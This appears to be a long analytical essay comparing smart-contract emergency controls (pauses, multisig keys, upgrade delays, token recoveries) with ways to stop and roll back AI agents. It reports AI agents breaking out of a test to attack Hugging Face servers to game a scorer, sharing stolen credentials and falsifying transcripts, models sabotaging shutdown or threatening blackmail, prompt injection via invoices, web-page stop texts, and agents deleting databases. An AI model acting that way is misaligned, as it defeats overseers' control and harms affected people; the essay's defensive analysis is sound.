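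On 11 September 2024, a developer at Radiant Capital received a Telegram message that seemed to come from a trusted former contractor, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*. Five weeks later, thieves took about $50 million from the protocol.

The thieves infected developers' devices with malware. Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem* explains that the malware manipulated Safe{Wallet}, the interface the developers used for multisig transactions, so that it displayed legitimate transaction data. The developers signed the thieves' transactions thinking they were routine. The Record reports that the devices showed no obvious warning signs beyond "minor glitches and error messages".

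The thieves needed only three of 11 keys to upgrade the protocol, according to *Radiant Capital Loses $50M to Second Blockchain Exploit This Year* (Kessler, 2024). Halborn, a security firm, points out that the large number of keyholders and the low threshold made the attack easier. If each keyholder independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling for the malware, the thieves have about a 9 per cent chance of getting three keys out of 11, but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting three out of five. A larger group does help in an emergency, because at least three keyholders are more likely to be awake.

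Radiant had an automatic pause, but it did not stop the theft on either of the two blockchains the thieves attacked. According to Hacken, another security firm, Radiant's monitoring service raised alerts when ownership of a key contract changed, when someone upgraded the lending pool, and when $32 million left. After the thieves had emptied every market on Arbitrum, the system paused the pool on BNB Smart Chain, but they still took $18 million there. A pause is a check in the contract's logic, so anyone who can replace the logic can also remove the check.

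Radiant's council then paused the protocol on Arbitrum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Elem and Talmon report that by 22:10, four and a half hours later, Radiant had also removed the compromised signers from the multisig. The thieves completed their attack only on Arbitrum and BNB Smart Chain, so the pause may well have protected the money on Base. COIN360 reports that Radiant still began winding down in June 2026 after failing to recover from the theft.

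### Bybit

In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a multisig wallet after thieves compromised the supplier of its signing software. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the Safe{Wallet} project, published the team's finding that the attack came through a compromised Safe{Wallet} developer machine and led to "a disguised malicious transaction". The foundation attributes the attack to Lazarus, a North Korean state-sponsored group.

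According to NCC Group, a security consultancy, the thieves had inserted code into the wallet's web interface that left it working normally until Bybit prepared a transaction. Bybit's staff then reviewed and approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction gave the thieves control of the wallet contract.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that Bybit's multisig wallet allowed DELEGATECALL operations, which let the attackers replace the wallet's logic. The signatures needed to move some of the funds were therefore also enough to replace the code that controlled all of them, a power that routine transfers don't require.

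Each signer had a separate hardware device that could have exposed the deception, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM said the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device. Trail of Bits recommends checking each transaction with a separate program on a separate secure computer, then comparing the result with the hardware device byte by byte. This is sound advice, but people who approve transfers every day will be tempted to skip such a tedious check.

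Attackers have continued to target signers. In April 2026 the trading protocol Drift lost $285 million after thieves spent several weeks deceiving its multisig keyholders, according to Runtime Verification, a software-security company. A multisig works well against one careless or dishonest keyholder, but it offers much less protection when all the keyholders trust the same screen or the same person.

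### Making the powers safer to hold

A key that can only pause a contract cannot take money from it, so its theft does far less damage than the theft of a key that can also upgrade the contract. Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and each year has a 5 per cent chance of an exploit that would take everything. If a pause saves 38 per cent of the money, the average for fixed keyholders in Elem and Talmon's cases, the ability to pause is worth $1.9 million a year. If the same key can also upgrade the contract, a thief who steals it can take the full $100 million, and the expected loss outweighs the benefit of the pause once the yearly chance of theft passes 1.9 per cent. If the key can only pause, and a malicious pause costs users $1 million, the key is worth having even if somebody steals it every year.

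The example ignores the value of repairs, and a pause may save less than 38 per cent. But the gap is so wide that better figures would probably not change the conclusion that developers should keep the powers to pause and upgrade under separate keys.

Delaying upgrades also gives people time to react to a malicious one. Ivanov and colleagues include such a delay in SafelyAdministrated, a code library they wrote for tokens. At Radiant, a 48-hour delay on ownership transfers and upgrades would have put two days between the first alert and the theft. A delay only helps if somebody can cancel the change with a key that the thieves don't have.

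A delay holds up urgent repairs, as at Compound, and also shows everyone what the repair changes, and so where the vulnerability is. The obvious answer is to pause the contract first and repair it afterwards, but that locks users out while the delay runs. The delay mechanism can also have bugs. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes a critical flaw in its own widely used delay contract. A volunteer reported the flaw, and OpenZeppelin found no critical case in which assets were at risk.

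Ivanov and colleagues propose a "safe pause" that any one of a contract's trustees can trigger. It stops all transactions immediately, but the contract reopens after a time limit, and nobody can pause it again until a waiting period has passed. Bigger changes need a vote of the trustees. If the time limit were one day and the waiting period six days, a thief with a trustee's key could keep the contract closed for at most a seventh of the time.

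A thief with both a trustee's key and an exploit could get around the safe pause by pausing the contract, waiting for it to reopen, and attacking during the period when nobody can pause it. The unexplained pause would warn the team, but they would have only the length of the pause to find and fix the flaw. Ivanov and colleagues tested that their code worked on a sample token, but not how well it resisted attacks. A longer pause that needs several signatures to extend would probably be better.

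Teams can also give the powers up. StakeWise, which used its multisig to recover $20.7 million of stolen assets in November 2025, proposed giving up those powers after using them. This keeps attackers from stealing the powers but also prevents the team from using them against the next theft, which was the problem with Balancer's older pools. MakerDAO, now called Sky, abandoned a mechanism for shutting down its whole system. Elem and Talmon cite the risk that somebody would trigger it maliciously and the enormous effort of unwinding everyone's positions. Dropping such a drastic control seems sensible.

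### Updates, credentials and stop buttons for agents

An agent's update channel is the closest equivalent of an upgrade key. Whoever controls it can change the model, the instructions or the tool code, and the agent will keep running with valid credentials. A thief could divert a supplier's payments without breaking into the bank, by adding one sentence to a payment agent's instructions saying that the supplier had changed its bank account.

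One change can also reach many agents at once. On Ethereum, 65,196 upgraded contracts share only 7,123 histories of logic versions, largely because many wallets use the same code. A company that runs hundreds of agents from one set of instructions is exposed in the same way. It can limit the damage by updating a few agents first and waiting before it updates the rest. This works like an upgrade delay, and it catches honest mistakes as well as malicious changes.

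Contract upgrades leave a public trace, even if block explorers often display it incorrectly. An agent's instructions change on a private server, where outsiders cannot see the change and raise an alarm. The company running the agent therefore needs its own record of changes, kept where the person making them cannot edit it.

The text an agent reads can also act as an unintended update channel. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice may change what it does. Guarding the official update channel is therefore necessary for an agent but not sufficient. Smart contracts don't have this problem, because persuasive text doesn't change their logic.

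A thief can use a stolen credential without the agent, so stopping the agent doesn't help, and the company has to revoke the credential. A payment limit at the bank is useful because it applies whether the request comes from the agent or the thief.

Human approval of an agent's payments can fail as it did at Bybit. If the software that runs the agent also displays the approval screen, an attacker who controls that software can show an employee a €12,300 payment to the usual supplier and send the bank a different one. The employee should approve the payment in the bank's own app, which shows the recipient and amount in the instructions the bank received. Checking those is much easier than comparing transaction hashes byte by byte, so people might do it.

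A thief cannot take money with a stop button alone, but could use it to shut down a company's fraud-monitoring agents before trying to steal. The company should therefore treat an unexplained stop as a possible attack, and have people or other software ready to take over the monitoring.

### The harm of false stops

Even a justified stop harms people who had nothing to do with the incident. In October 2022, the operators of BNB Chain halted the whole network during a $570 million bridge exploit. Elem and Talmon say this reduced further losses but also suspended everyone else's activity. A stop triggered by a false alarm causes the same disruption without preventing any losses.

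In their model of emergency controls, Elem and Talmon treat the harm from this disruption as the same however long the stop lasts. They argue that extending a pause from one hour to three does not triple its effect. That may be roughly right for a token exchange, but it is a poor assumption for a payment system, where a short stop delays some purchases and a three-day stop may keep people from getting their wages. Similarly, a three-day power cut is far worse than a one-hour cut because food spoils and backup batteries run out.

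An attacker can cause some false stops without stealing a key. Anyone can use up a shared rate limit, such as the token bridge limit of $1 million that refills over an hour. A trader with enough money could move that amount across the bridge and leave other users waiting, while paying little more than the fees. An agent that stops automatically after a certain number of suspicious events is open to the same abuse, because an outsider may be able to produce those events. More sensitive alarms catch more real attacks, but they also make false stops easier to trigger.

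The harm from false stops depends as much on what happens after the stop as on how often they occur. Suppose a grid operator uses agents to control 200 batteries of 5 megawatts each. If a false stop disconnects all of them during the evening peak, the grid suddenly loses up to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. If the batteries continue with the last approved schedule until a person takes over, the same false stop may do no harm for several hours. A payment agent, by contrast, is usually safest if it holds new payments and lets staff release the urgent ones.

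Interrupting an agent can therefore be less disruptive than pausing a contract, which shuts out every user. But this advantage depends on having somebody who can still do the agent's work, so a company that has replaced its whole payments team with agents has lost much of it.

### Whose trust the control costs

Elem and Talmon's model also includes a cost that a protocol bears even if nobody ever uses the emergency power. They calculate it as

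standing cost = market value × discount rate × (1 − average sentiment)

The discount rate is how much less people value the protocol because somebody can override it. Sentiment ranges from −1 (hostile) to +1 (supportive). A protocol worth $1 billion, with a discount rate of 1 per cent and neutral sentiment, would have a standing cost of $10 million.

To estimate sentiment, Elem and Talmon ran 271 forum and social media posts through a program that scores words as positive or negative. The average was +0.028, practically neutral. Discussion of StakeWise's recovery scored +0.210, while general discussion of emergency pauses scored −0.128. People may well like a rescue more than the power that makes it possible, but the program would also give lower scores to any discussion of theft. Elem and Talmon say these scores support their formula. But the scores do not show that a pause function lowers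 a protocol's market value, or by how much, so the size of this cost remains a guess.

For a company running its own agent, the discount rate should be close to zero, because the company never promised anyone an unstoppable agent. A manufacturer's suppliers, for example, would probably worry more if it couldn't stop the agent that orders its steel.

The same risk arises when one company controls an agent that works for somebody else. If a software supplier can change the instructions of an agent that manages its customers' money, those customers are in much the same position as Alice, whose tokens depended on a proxy that somebody else could upgrade. They might reasonably ask for notice before a change, a chance to refuse it, and their own stop button.

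## Can the stop be worked around?

A smart contract does not react when somebody pauses it, so anyone trying to defeat the pause is outside the contract, and is usually a thief. An AI agent may itself resist being stopped. Perez sees this as the difference between agents and all earlier machines. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests, but managers and engineers had planned the deception and the cars only ran the software. The law has long dealt with people who resist, but it could always treat the machine as inert.

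The difference is real, but it explains less than it seems to. Thieves also get around stops on blockchains, and an agent's work can continue after a stop even if the agent doesn't resist, because the stop may not cover everything the agent had started.

### The Sonic freeze

The attack on Balancer in November 2025 also affected Sonic, a blockchain whose developer, Sonic Labs, can freeze individual accounts. Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, apparently while most of the money was still there. According to Elem and Talmon, 78.5 per cent of it was moved out anyway. The freeze blocked direct transfers from the frozen address, but a signed approval let another, unfrozen address move the tokens.

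A faster freeze of the same kind would have had the same gap, because the freeze checked who was sending the transaction rather than whose balance would fall. Checking the account losing tokens, in the token's own code, would have blocked both routes. Elem and Talmon similarly conclude that an account freeze has to cover signed approvals as well as transactions.

Sonic's developers could have found the gap beforehand by listing the functions that can move a token, since these are public and limited in number. Nobody can make a comparable list of actions for an agent that has a web browser and can write its own programs.

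### Places to stop an agent

Perez describes several places where somebody can intervene in an agentic AI system. A "hard" stop revokes the agent's identity and authorisations. A "soft" stop removes only some of its permissions or tools. The owner of the chips may also be able to halt the computation. No single party controls all these places, so a stop at one usually leaves something running.

Suppose an airline uses an agent to rebook passengers after a storm. The agent changes flights, books hotel rooms and schedules text messages, and it has started a second agent to handle refunds. The refund agent uses another developer's model and runs on a different cloud service. The airline then discovers that the rebooking agent is sending families to the wrong cities.

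| Where the stop applies | Who can apply it | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Every step that needs a new answer from that model | Scheduled messages and the refund agent |
| The harness | The airline | The rebooking loop | Scheduled messages, the refund agent and requests already sent |
| One tool | The airline or the hotel service | New hotel bookings | Flight changes, messages and refunds |
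| A credential | Whoever issued it | Requests that carry it | The loop, and anything it can reach with other credentials |
| The servers | The cloud company | Every program on those machines, including unrelated ones | The refund agent and the messaging service |

None of these stops covers everything, and the broadest ones also do the most damage to other people's work. A developer that withdraws a model, for example, cuts off every customer who uses it. The airline could combine several stops, but if it cancels the scheduled messages before it stops the loop, the agent may schedule more. Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, because a clean stop has to deal in turn with each task the agent has scheduled and each instruction it has sent.

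Even at a single site, different parties may hold the permissions needed to stop an agent. The airline might be able to end the agent's program, while only its IT contractor can prevent the server from restarting it automatically. Smart contracts have a milder version of this problem: a protocol that runs on three blockchains must be paused on each one, but its developers know where all three copies are.

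### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved several partial stops. Its early stages took place inside OpenAI's research network, where staff had decided on 27 June not to stop the test that was causing unusual activity. By 4 July, the agents were using the shared software store so heavily that it crashed.

OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness staff had found. This also happened to erase the message board the agents had built there. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had regained access to the internet through a different weakness and set up a new message board. The people leading the response had not yet understood how important the message board was. They had repaired the faults they knew about and restarted the same kind of test, with agents that still had the same reasons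 to look for a way out.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers by using flaws in the company's own systems and credentials that its customers had accidentally exposed online. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which language model powered it or who was running it.

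Hugging Face could therefore stop an intrusion without identifying the intruder, just as a guardian can pause a contract without knowing who the thief is. Its investigators wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

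But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. On 17 July OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still running, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the break-in.

METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most of them never took part.

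Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why, so Hugging Face's response may be only part of why the intrusion ended. By contrast, pausing a contract records a timestamped transaction on the blockchain, so researchers can usually tell whether the pause came before or after the money stopped moving.

Stopping everything took OpenAI ten days from the alert, although it controlled the models and the test environment:

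- On 19 and 20 July, it began stopping the tests and then blocked them from running at all. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.
- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which staff had missed because it received little traffic.

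METR concludes that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tests they couldn't solve honestly. Nothing in this account suggests that they were trying to stay switched on. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent with an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible would have had much less reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases.

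Some agents found the message board, recognised that the others were attacking somebody's infrastructure and declined to join. Another paused because it doubted it had permission, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". If an agent does not check who is giving the instructions, an impostor can restart it as easily as stop it.

### The theory of an agent that accepts a stop

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction from outside, including an order to shut down. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) traces the idea to Soares and colleagues (2015). Corrigibility is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. An agent that has to deliver a report by Friday can't deliver it if someone switches it off on Thursday, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

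The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) is a simple model of when an agent does better by letting a person decide. The agent's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act immediately, or propose the action and let the person switch the agent off.

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent is considering a large order. There is a 70 per cent chance that the order is worth €60 to the owner and a 30 per cent chance that it costs the owner €50. Switching the agent off is worth nothing either way. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is

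0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 50 = 27

If it defers to an owner who always judges correctly, the good order goes ahead and the bad one does not:

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42

Deferring is worth €15 more, so the agent has a reason to leave the off switch alone. But owners make mistakes. If the owner judges correctly with probability q, whether the order is good or bad, the expected value of deferring is

42q − 15(1 − q) = 57q − 15

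Deferring is worth more than the €27 the agent would get without asking only if q, the probability that the owner is right, is above 42/57, or about 74 per cent. If the owner is right 90 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about €36. At 60 per cent, it is worth about €19, and the agent would do better to ignore the owner. If the owner approves everything without reading it, the result is still €27, so asking adds nothing.

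The agent also has less reason to defer when it is confident that the order is good. If it is 95 per cent sure, acting is worth €54.50 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth only €57. The owner would have to be right about 96 per cent of the time for deferring to be worth as much as acting. This is worrying because an agent can be very confident and wrong, and that is when people most need the switch to work.

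The game also assumes the agent cares about the owner's €60. An agent that cares only about its score on a test learns nothing useful from the owner's objection, so it has no reason to defer. And nobody programs a language model with sums like these. The game is a better guide to what designers should aim for than to what a model will do.

Agents that learn from experience raise a different problem, because repeated interruptions can teach them to avoid or seek interruption. Perez cites 2016 work by Orseau and Armstrong that found this. Suppose staff interrupt an invoice agent whenever it opens one supplier's files, because those files need a person's attention. If training rewards finished invoices, the agent may learn to neglect that supplier. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent "safely interruptible" if interruptions don't distort its learning in this way, and they showed that only some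 learning methods can have this property.

A valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring a stop. If the penalty is 1,000 points, for example, an agent still gains by ignoring the stop to finish a task worth 2,000. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that obeying the stop has to take absolute priority over every other goal. Thornley has proved that agents meeting fairly modest conditions of rationality will often try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, or in some cases try to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Patience is useful in an agent that works on long projects, but it can make this problem worse.

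Conitzer has proposed an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. As long as it is too weak to bring this about, it pursues a secondary goal of doing useful work. If it ever becomes capable enough to defeat its controls, it shuts itself down. The scheme works only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which the agent's design cannot guarantee.

None of this theory is needed for a smart contract. Its pause check is a line of code that either runs or doesn't, and the contract isn't rewarded for finishing a withdrawal, so there is no incentive to bypass the check.

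### Whether models accept shutdown

In experiments, models sometimes resist being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which a shutdown would prevent the model from finishing a task. Perez reports that some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's). In an Anthropic study, leading models in a simulated company threatened to expose an executive's secrets in 79 to 96 per cent of runs when the company was about to replace them.

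These tests used 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and the researchers designed the situations to provoke conflict. Perez points out that the models often suspected they were being tested and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. In a 2026 benchmark that used realistic, harmless scenarios, the misalignment rate for resisting shutdown was 15.8 per cent, among the lowest for any motive covered, while the rate for avoiding effort was 26.0 per cent.

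Still, 15.8 per cent is far too high for a control that depends on the model's agreement. If a company sends a shutdown request to 500 agents and each has a 15.8 per cent chance of ignoring it, about 79 will keep running. The benchmark's rate is not a direct measure of that chance, but even at 1 per cent, about five would keep running.

Drift may be a more common problem than open resistance. An agent drifts when it takes a series of steps that each look reasonable but together carry it well beyond its task. Perez cites a monitor that detected 94.7 per cent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, that gives about 37 seconds' warning, which is enough for an automatic stop but hardly enough for a person to intervene.

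### KILLBENCH

A website owner cannot retrain somebody else's malicious agent or reach the computer it runs on, but does control the text the agent reads on the site. Lee and colleagues used a benchmark they call KILLBENCH to test whether text on a web page can work as a kill switch.

The tests used a new set of 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. The requests went to agents based on five models, in up to four configurations. One configuration could also process images, one had instructions to ignore any stop message on a page, and one used a model with its safety training removed. The second page each agent visited contained one of four stop texts. A run counted as a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it read the text, before doing anything harmful.

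The halt rates below leave out runs in which the agent had already refused the request. The last column comes from a separate test of GPT-5.2 on 250 legitimate tasks.

| Text on the page | Average halt rate for malicious agents | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| A text found by automated search, AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.80% |
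| A legal warning that cites real statutes | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| A string of characters optimised against another model | 3.7% | 48.39% |

Stop rates varied widely. AutoGuard stopped 98.11 per cent of runs by the image-processing agent based on Grok-4.3. Across all four texts, the average rate was 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.9 per cent for Google's Gemma 4. When agents were instructed to ignore stop messages, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4 per cent. The operators of the agents an owner would most want to stop can therefore most easily make the stop fail.

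The legal warning worked on some models with safety training but stopped only 0.16 per cent of runs by the model without safety training. AutoGuard and the direct command still stopped more than a third of that model's runs. A model can evidently obey an order on a web page even if it would not refuse the harmful task, which is also why legitimate agents stopped so often.

All four texts harm legitimate users too much to be practical for general use. Suppose a shop's website receives 1,000 legitimate agents and ten malicious ones, all based on GPT-5.2. AutoGuard would immediately stop about five of the malicious agents, but the legitimate agents would complete only about 220 tasks, down from 787. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would limit the harm, but customers' agents also need the payment page.

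Halt rates would also be lower in practice, because the benchmark ensures that the agent sees the text. If only half of malicious agents read the page in a form that includes the text, a 47 per cent halt rate becomes about 24 per cent. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. They present the benchmark as a way to measure progress and don't recommend any of the texts as a finished defence.

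KILLBENCH is good evidence that nobody should rely on asking an agent to stop, but much weaker evidence about kill switches in general, because it tests only written requests. The smart-contract equivalent would be a notice asking callers not to withdraw money while the withdrawal function stays open.

### Stops outside the agent

Perez argues persuasively that a model's resistance need not prevent a stop. An ordinary program has to carry out the model's requests, so someone can stop the system without the model's cooperation by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. A bank's check of the agent's credential is then like the line in a contract that reverts every withdrawal during a pause.

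For most business agents, this makes the stop work like a contract pause again. A payment agent that can reach only the company's invoices and one bank has little chance of getting around the bank's login system. Even a model that resisted shutdown in 97 per cent of laboratory runs could not make another payment through the bank without a valid login. The company needs to know which credentials each agent holds and give each agent its own. OpenAI's agents shared a credential for the software store, so revoking it to stop one agent would have cut off the rest. After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work.

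The analogy is weaker for a capable agent with internet access. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that belonged to other people. One agent found 14 that worked and shared them with the rest. Those would still have worked if OpenAI had revoked every credential it had issued. The freeze on Sonic failed in much the same way, because it covered the attacker's known address and the attacker had another.

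Immutability makes a contract's pause stronger than the equivalent control on an ordinary server, provided that a thief does not hold an upgrade key. A thief who breaks into one computer on a blockchain can't remove the pause check, because the other computers would reject the result. But a login system usually belongs to one organisation, and an intruder who gains control of it can issue new credentials. OpenAI's agents did this to the company's software store more than once. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind.

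Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. That is the right standard, but after July 2026 nobody should assume that a control meets it just because it runs on a different machine. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A company therefore needs to keep both the stop and the evidence for it out of the agent's reach.

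It is often better to lock the thing the agent is acting on than to revoke the agent's credential. If a company has its bank block all outgoing payments from an account, no agent can pay from it, whatever credential it uses. This is also closer to a contract pause, and it has the same disadvantage, since the company's own staff can't pay anyone from that account either. A company could limit the disruption by giving its agents a separate account holding only a few days' money.

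Credentials that expire quickly also help when nobody has a complete list of what is running. Suppose each agent's access lasts 15 minutes and a system the agents cannot reach has to renew it. When the operator stops the renewals, all the agents lose that access within 15 minutes, including any the staff have forgotten about. But a fault in the renewal system will also stop every agent that was working properly.

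## Can the actions be undone?

People usually call blockchains immutable and ordinary software changeable, but either word can refer to four things: the code, the stored data, the record of past transactions, and effects outside the system. Replacing a hacked contract's code, for example, does not return the stolen money.

### Four kinds of immutability

| | Blockchain | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
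| Code | Nobody can edit a deployed contract, but a proxy can switch to a new one | The operator can replace it at any time |
| Stored data | Changes only as the contract's code or the network's rules allow | An administrator can usually edit it directly or restore a backup |
| Record of transactions | Every participant can keep a copy, so erasing an entry is nearly impossible | The operator can alter or delete the logs |
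| Effects outside the system | Goods shipped in return for a payment stay shipped | An email stays read |

An ordinary operator can change code, data and logs more freely than a smart contract's developer can, but effects outside their systems are equally hard for both to undo.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Somebody has a full record of that state.
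- Whoever is restoring it can already write it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

After tokens are stolen, anyone can look up what each account held before the theft, but the victim can't restore those balances. If an agent deletes a company's database, the administrator has the access needed to restore it but may not have a complete copy. If an agent publishes a customer list, the administrator can take the page down, but people who have already read it still know the names.

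### Recoveries on blockchains

Stolen tokens can be recovered if whoever controls the record of who holds them agrees to change it. That is the issuing company or community for some tokens, and the network as a whole for a blockchain's own currency, such as ether.

After the attack on Balancer in November 2025, the thief's wallet held some osETH and osGNO, which are tokens issued by StakeWise. According to Elem and Talmon, StakeWise's contracts let a "controller" destroy and create these tokens. A multisig of seven stakeholders, only one of which was StakeWise's core team, used this role to destroy the tokens in the thief's wallet and create new ones at an address the community controlled. This recovered $20.7 million without disrupting other users. The protocol Yearn recovered about $2.4 million in a similar way after a separate attack that month, with help from the company that issued the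 stolen tokens.

This method works only while the thief still holds the tokens. If the thief had already swapped the osETH for ether, StakeWise could not have recovered the ether, and burning the osETH would have taken it from whoever bought it. Anyone who holds such tokens also has to accept that somebody else can destroy or freeze them. Issuers also use these powers in cases other than theft. In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million of its dollar-pegged token in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

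In December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain and got away with about $3.9 million. The network's operators halted the whole chain, then restricted 1,060 addresses, fewer than 0.01 per cent of all accounts. A council with limited powers destroyed the counterfeits without reversing other users' transactions. This protected the value of everyone else's tokens, but it could not by itself recover money that had left the network.

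Larger recoveries required a change to the network's rules. After the Cetus theft, Sui's operators froze $162 million but could not move it without the thief's signature until an upgrade to the network removed that requirement. Holders of 90.9 per cent of the stake (the currency that gives voting power on Sui) voted for the upgrade, and the Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The money went to a multisig wallet that needed four of six signatures, with keys held by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm.

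Gnosis Chain recovered $9.4 million after the Balancer attack through a hard fork, a change of rules that participants have to adopt to stay on the same chain. The board in charge of its bridge had also blocked transfers of several major tokens off the chain. That protected assets but delayed withdrawals by people uninvolved in the theft.

The best-known recovery is Ethereum's hard fork of July 2016. The DAO's code kept the thief from withdrawing the stolen ether for several weeks, giving the community time to debate a response and carry it out. The fork moved the ether to a new contract, where investors could claim it. But some participants rejected the fork and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic. This split the network permanently, and the thief kept the stolen ether on the original chain.

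All of these recoveries depended on the assets staying where somebody could reach them. They also took unusual cooperation. A community may change its rules to recover $162 million, but nobody will organise a network-wide vote over one user's $10,000 loss.

### Rewriting history and adding to it

The DAO fork, often called a rollback, left the theft in Ethereum's records and added an exceptional transfer that offset it. StakeWise's burning and reissuing of tokens also left the earlier transactions in place. Both were compensating actions, and the outcome for the victims was much the same as if the earlier transactions had been erased.

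To rewrite history, participants have to discard the blocks that contain the theft and build a different chain from an earlier point. Bitcoin's participants rewrote history this way in August 2010, when the network was tiny, after a bug created 184 billion coins. On a busy network, discarding four hours of blocks to remove one theft would also remove everyone else's transactions from those hours. If Alice had sold her car for tokens during that time, the rewrite would return the tokens to the buyer, who would still have the car.

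A compensating action leaves Alice's sale alone, but somebody has to decide which accounts to change. If one in 20 of the addresses Flow restricted had belonged to an innocent person, 53 people would have wrongly lost access to their money. That would still be far better than reversing every user's transactions.

The same choice arises with ordinary files and databases. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes let someone else edit it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. The first restored the whole saved file, which also erased the other person's work. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The third merged the versions, which kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

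In a database test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state, so a before-and-after comparison would have passed even though the other person's row was lost. Anyone who restores a company's data after an agent's mistake has to check what staff and customers have done since.

### Reverting the agent and restoring its data

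Reverting a model is usually easy if its developer has kept the previous version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Restoring the earlier version could not undo the advice that people had already received.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested how well reverting works for an agent that rewrites its own instructions. Putting back a saved copy of the old instructions restored the original behaviour to within a margin of one task in 20. The researchers then asked an AI system to undo the changes without seeing the old instructions. Its versions scored about 0.16 lower than a saved copy, on a measure where two runs of the same unchanged agent scored about 0.98. The size of the gap is uncertain because the AI system wrote only three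 versions, all very similar, but the result still supports keeping a saved copy.

A copy of the instructions may not be enough to restore an earlier version of an agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a recovery package also include the agent's configuration, the versions of its tools, and whatever the old version needs to read the current memory. An old version that cannot read notes in a new format may fail as soon as staff restore it. The paper also recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance.

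An agent's memory can also preserve a mistake in several places. If a payment agent stores a forged bank account number for a supplier and later copies it into a summary, deleting the original note leaves the number in the summary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The review is not exhaustive, but it found much more work on storing and retrieving memories than on repairing them.

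Restoring an agent without restoring the systems it acted on can make things worse. If the payment agent paid an invoice at 9:05 a.m. and staff then return it to its 9:00 state, it no longer has a record of the payment and may send it again. Staff therefore have to preserve the record of completed payments when they roll back the agent.

Several recent incidents show how much depends on backups:

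- Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds.
- Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.
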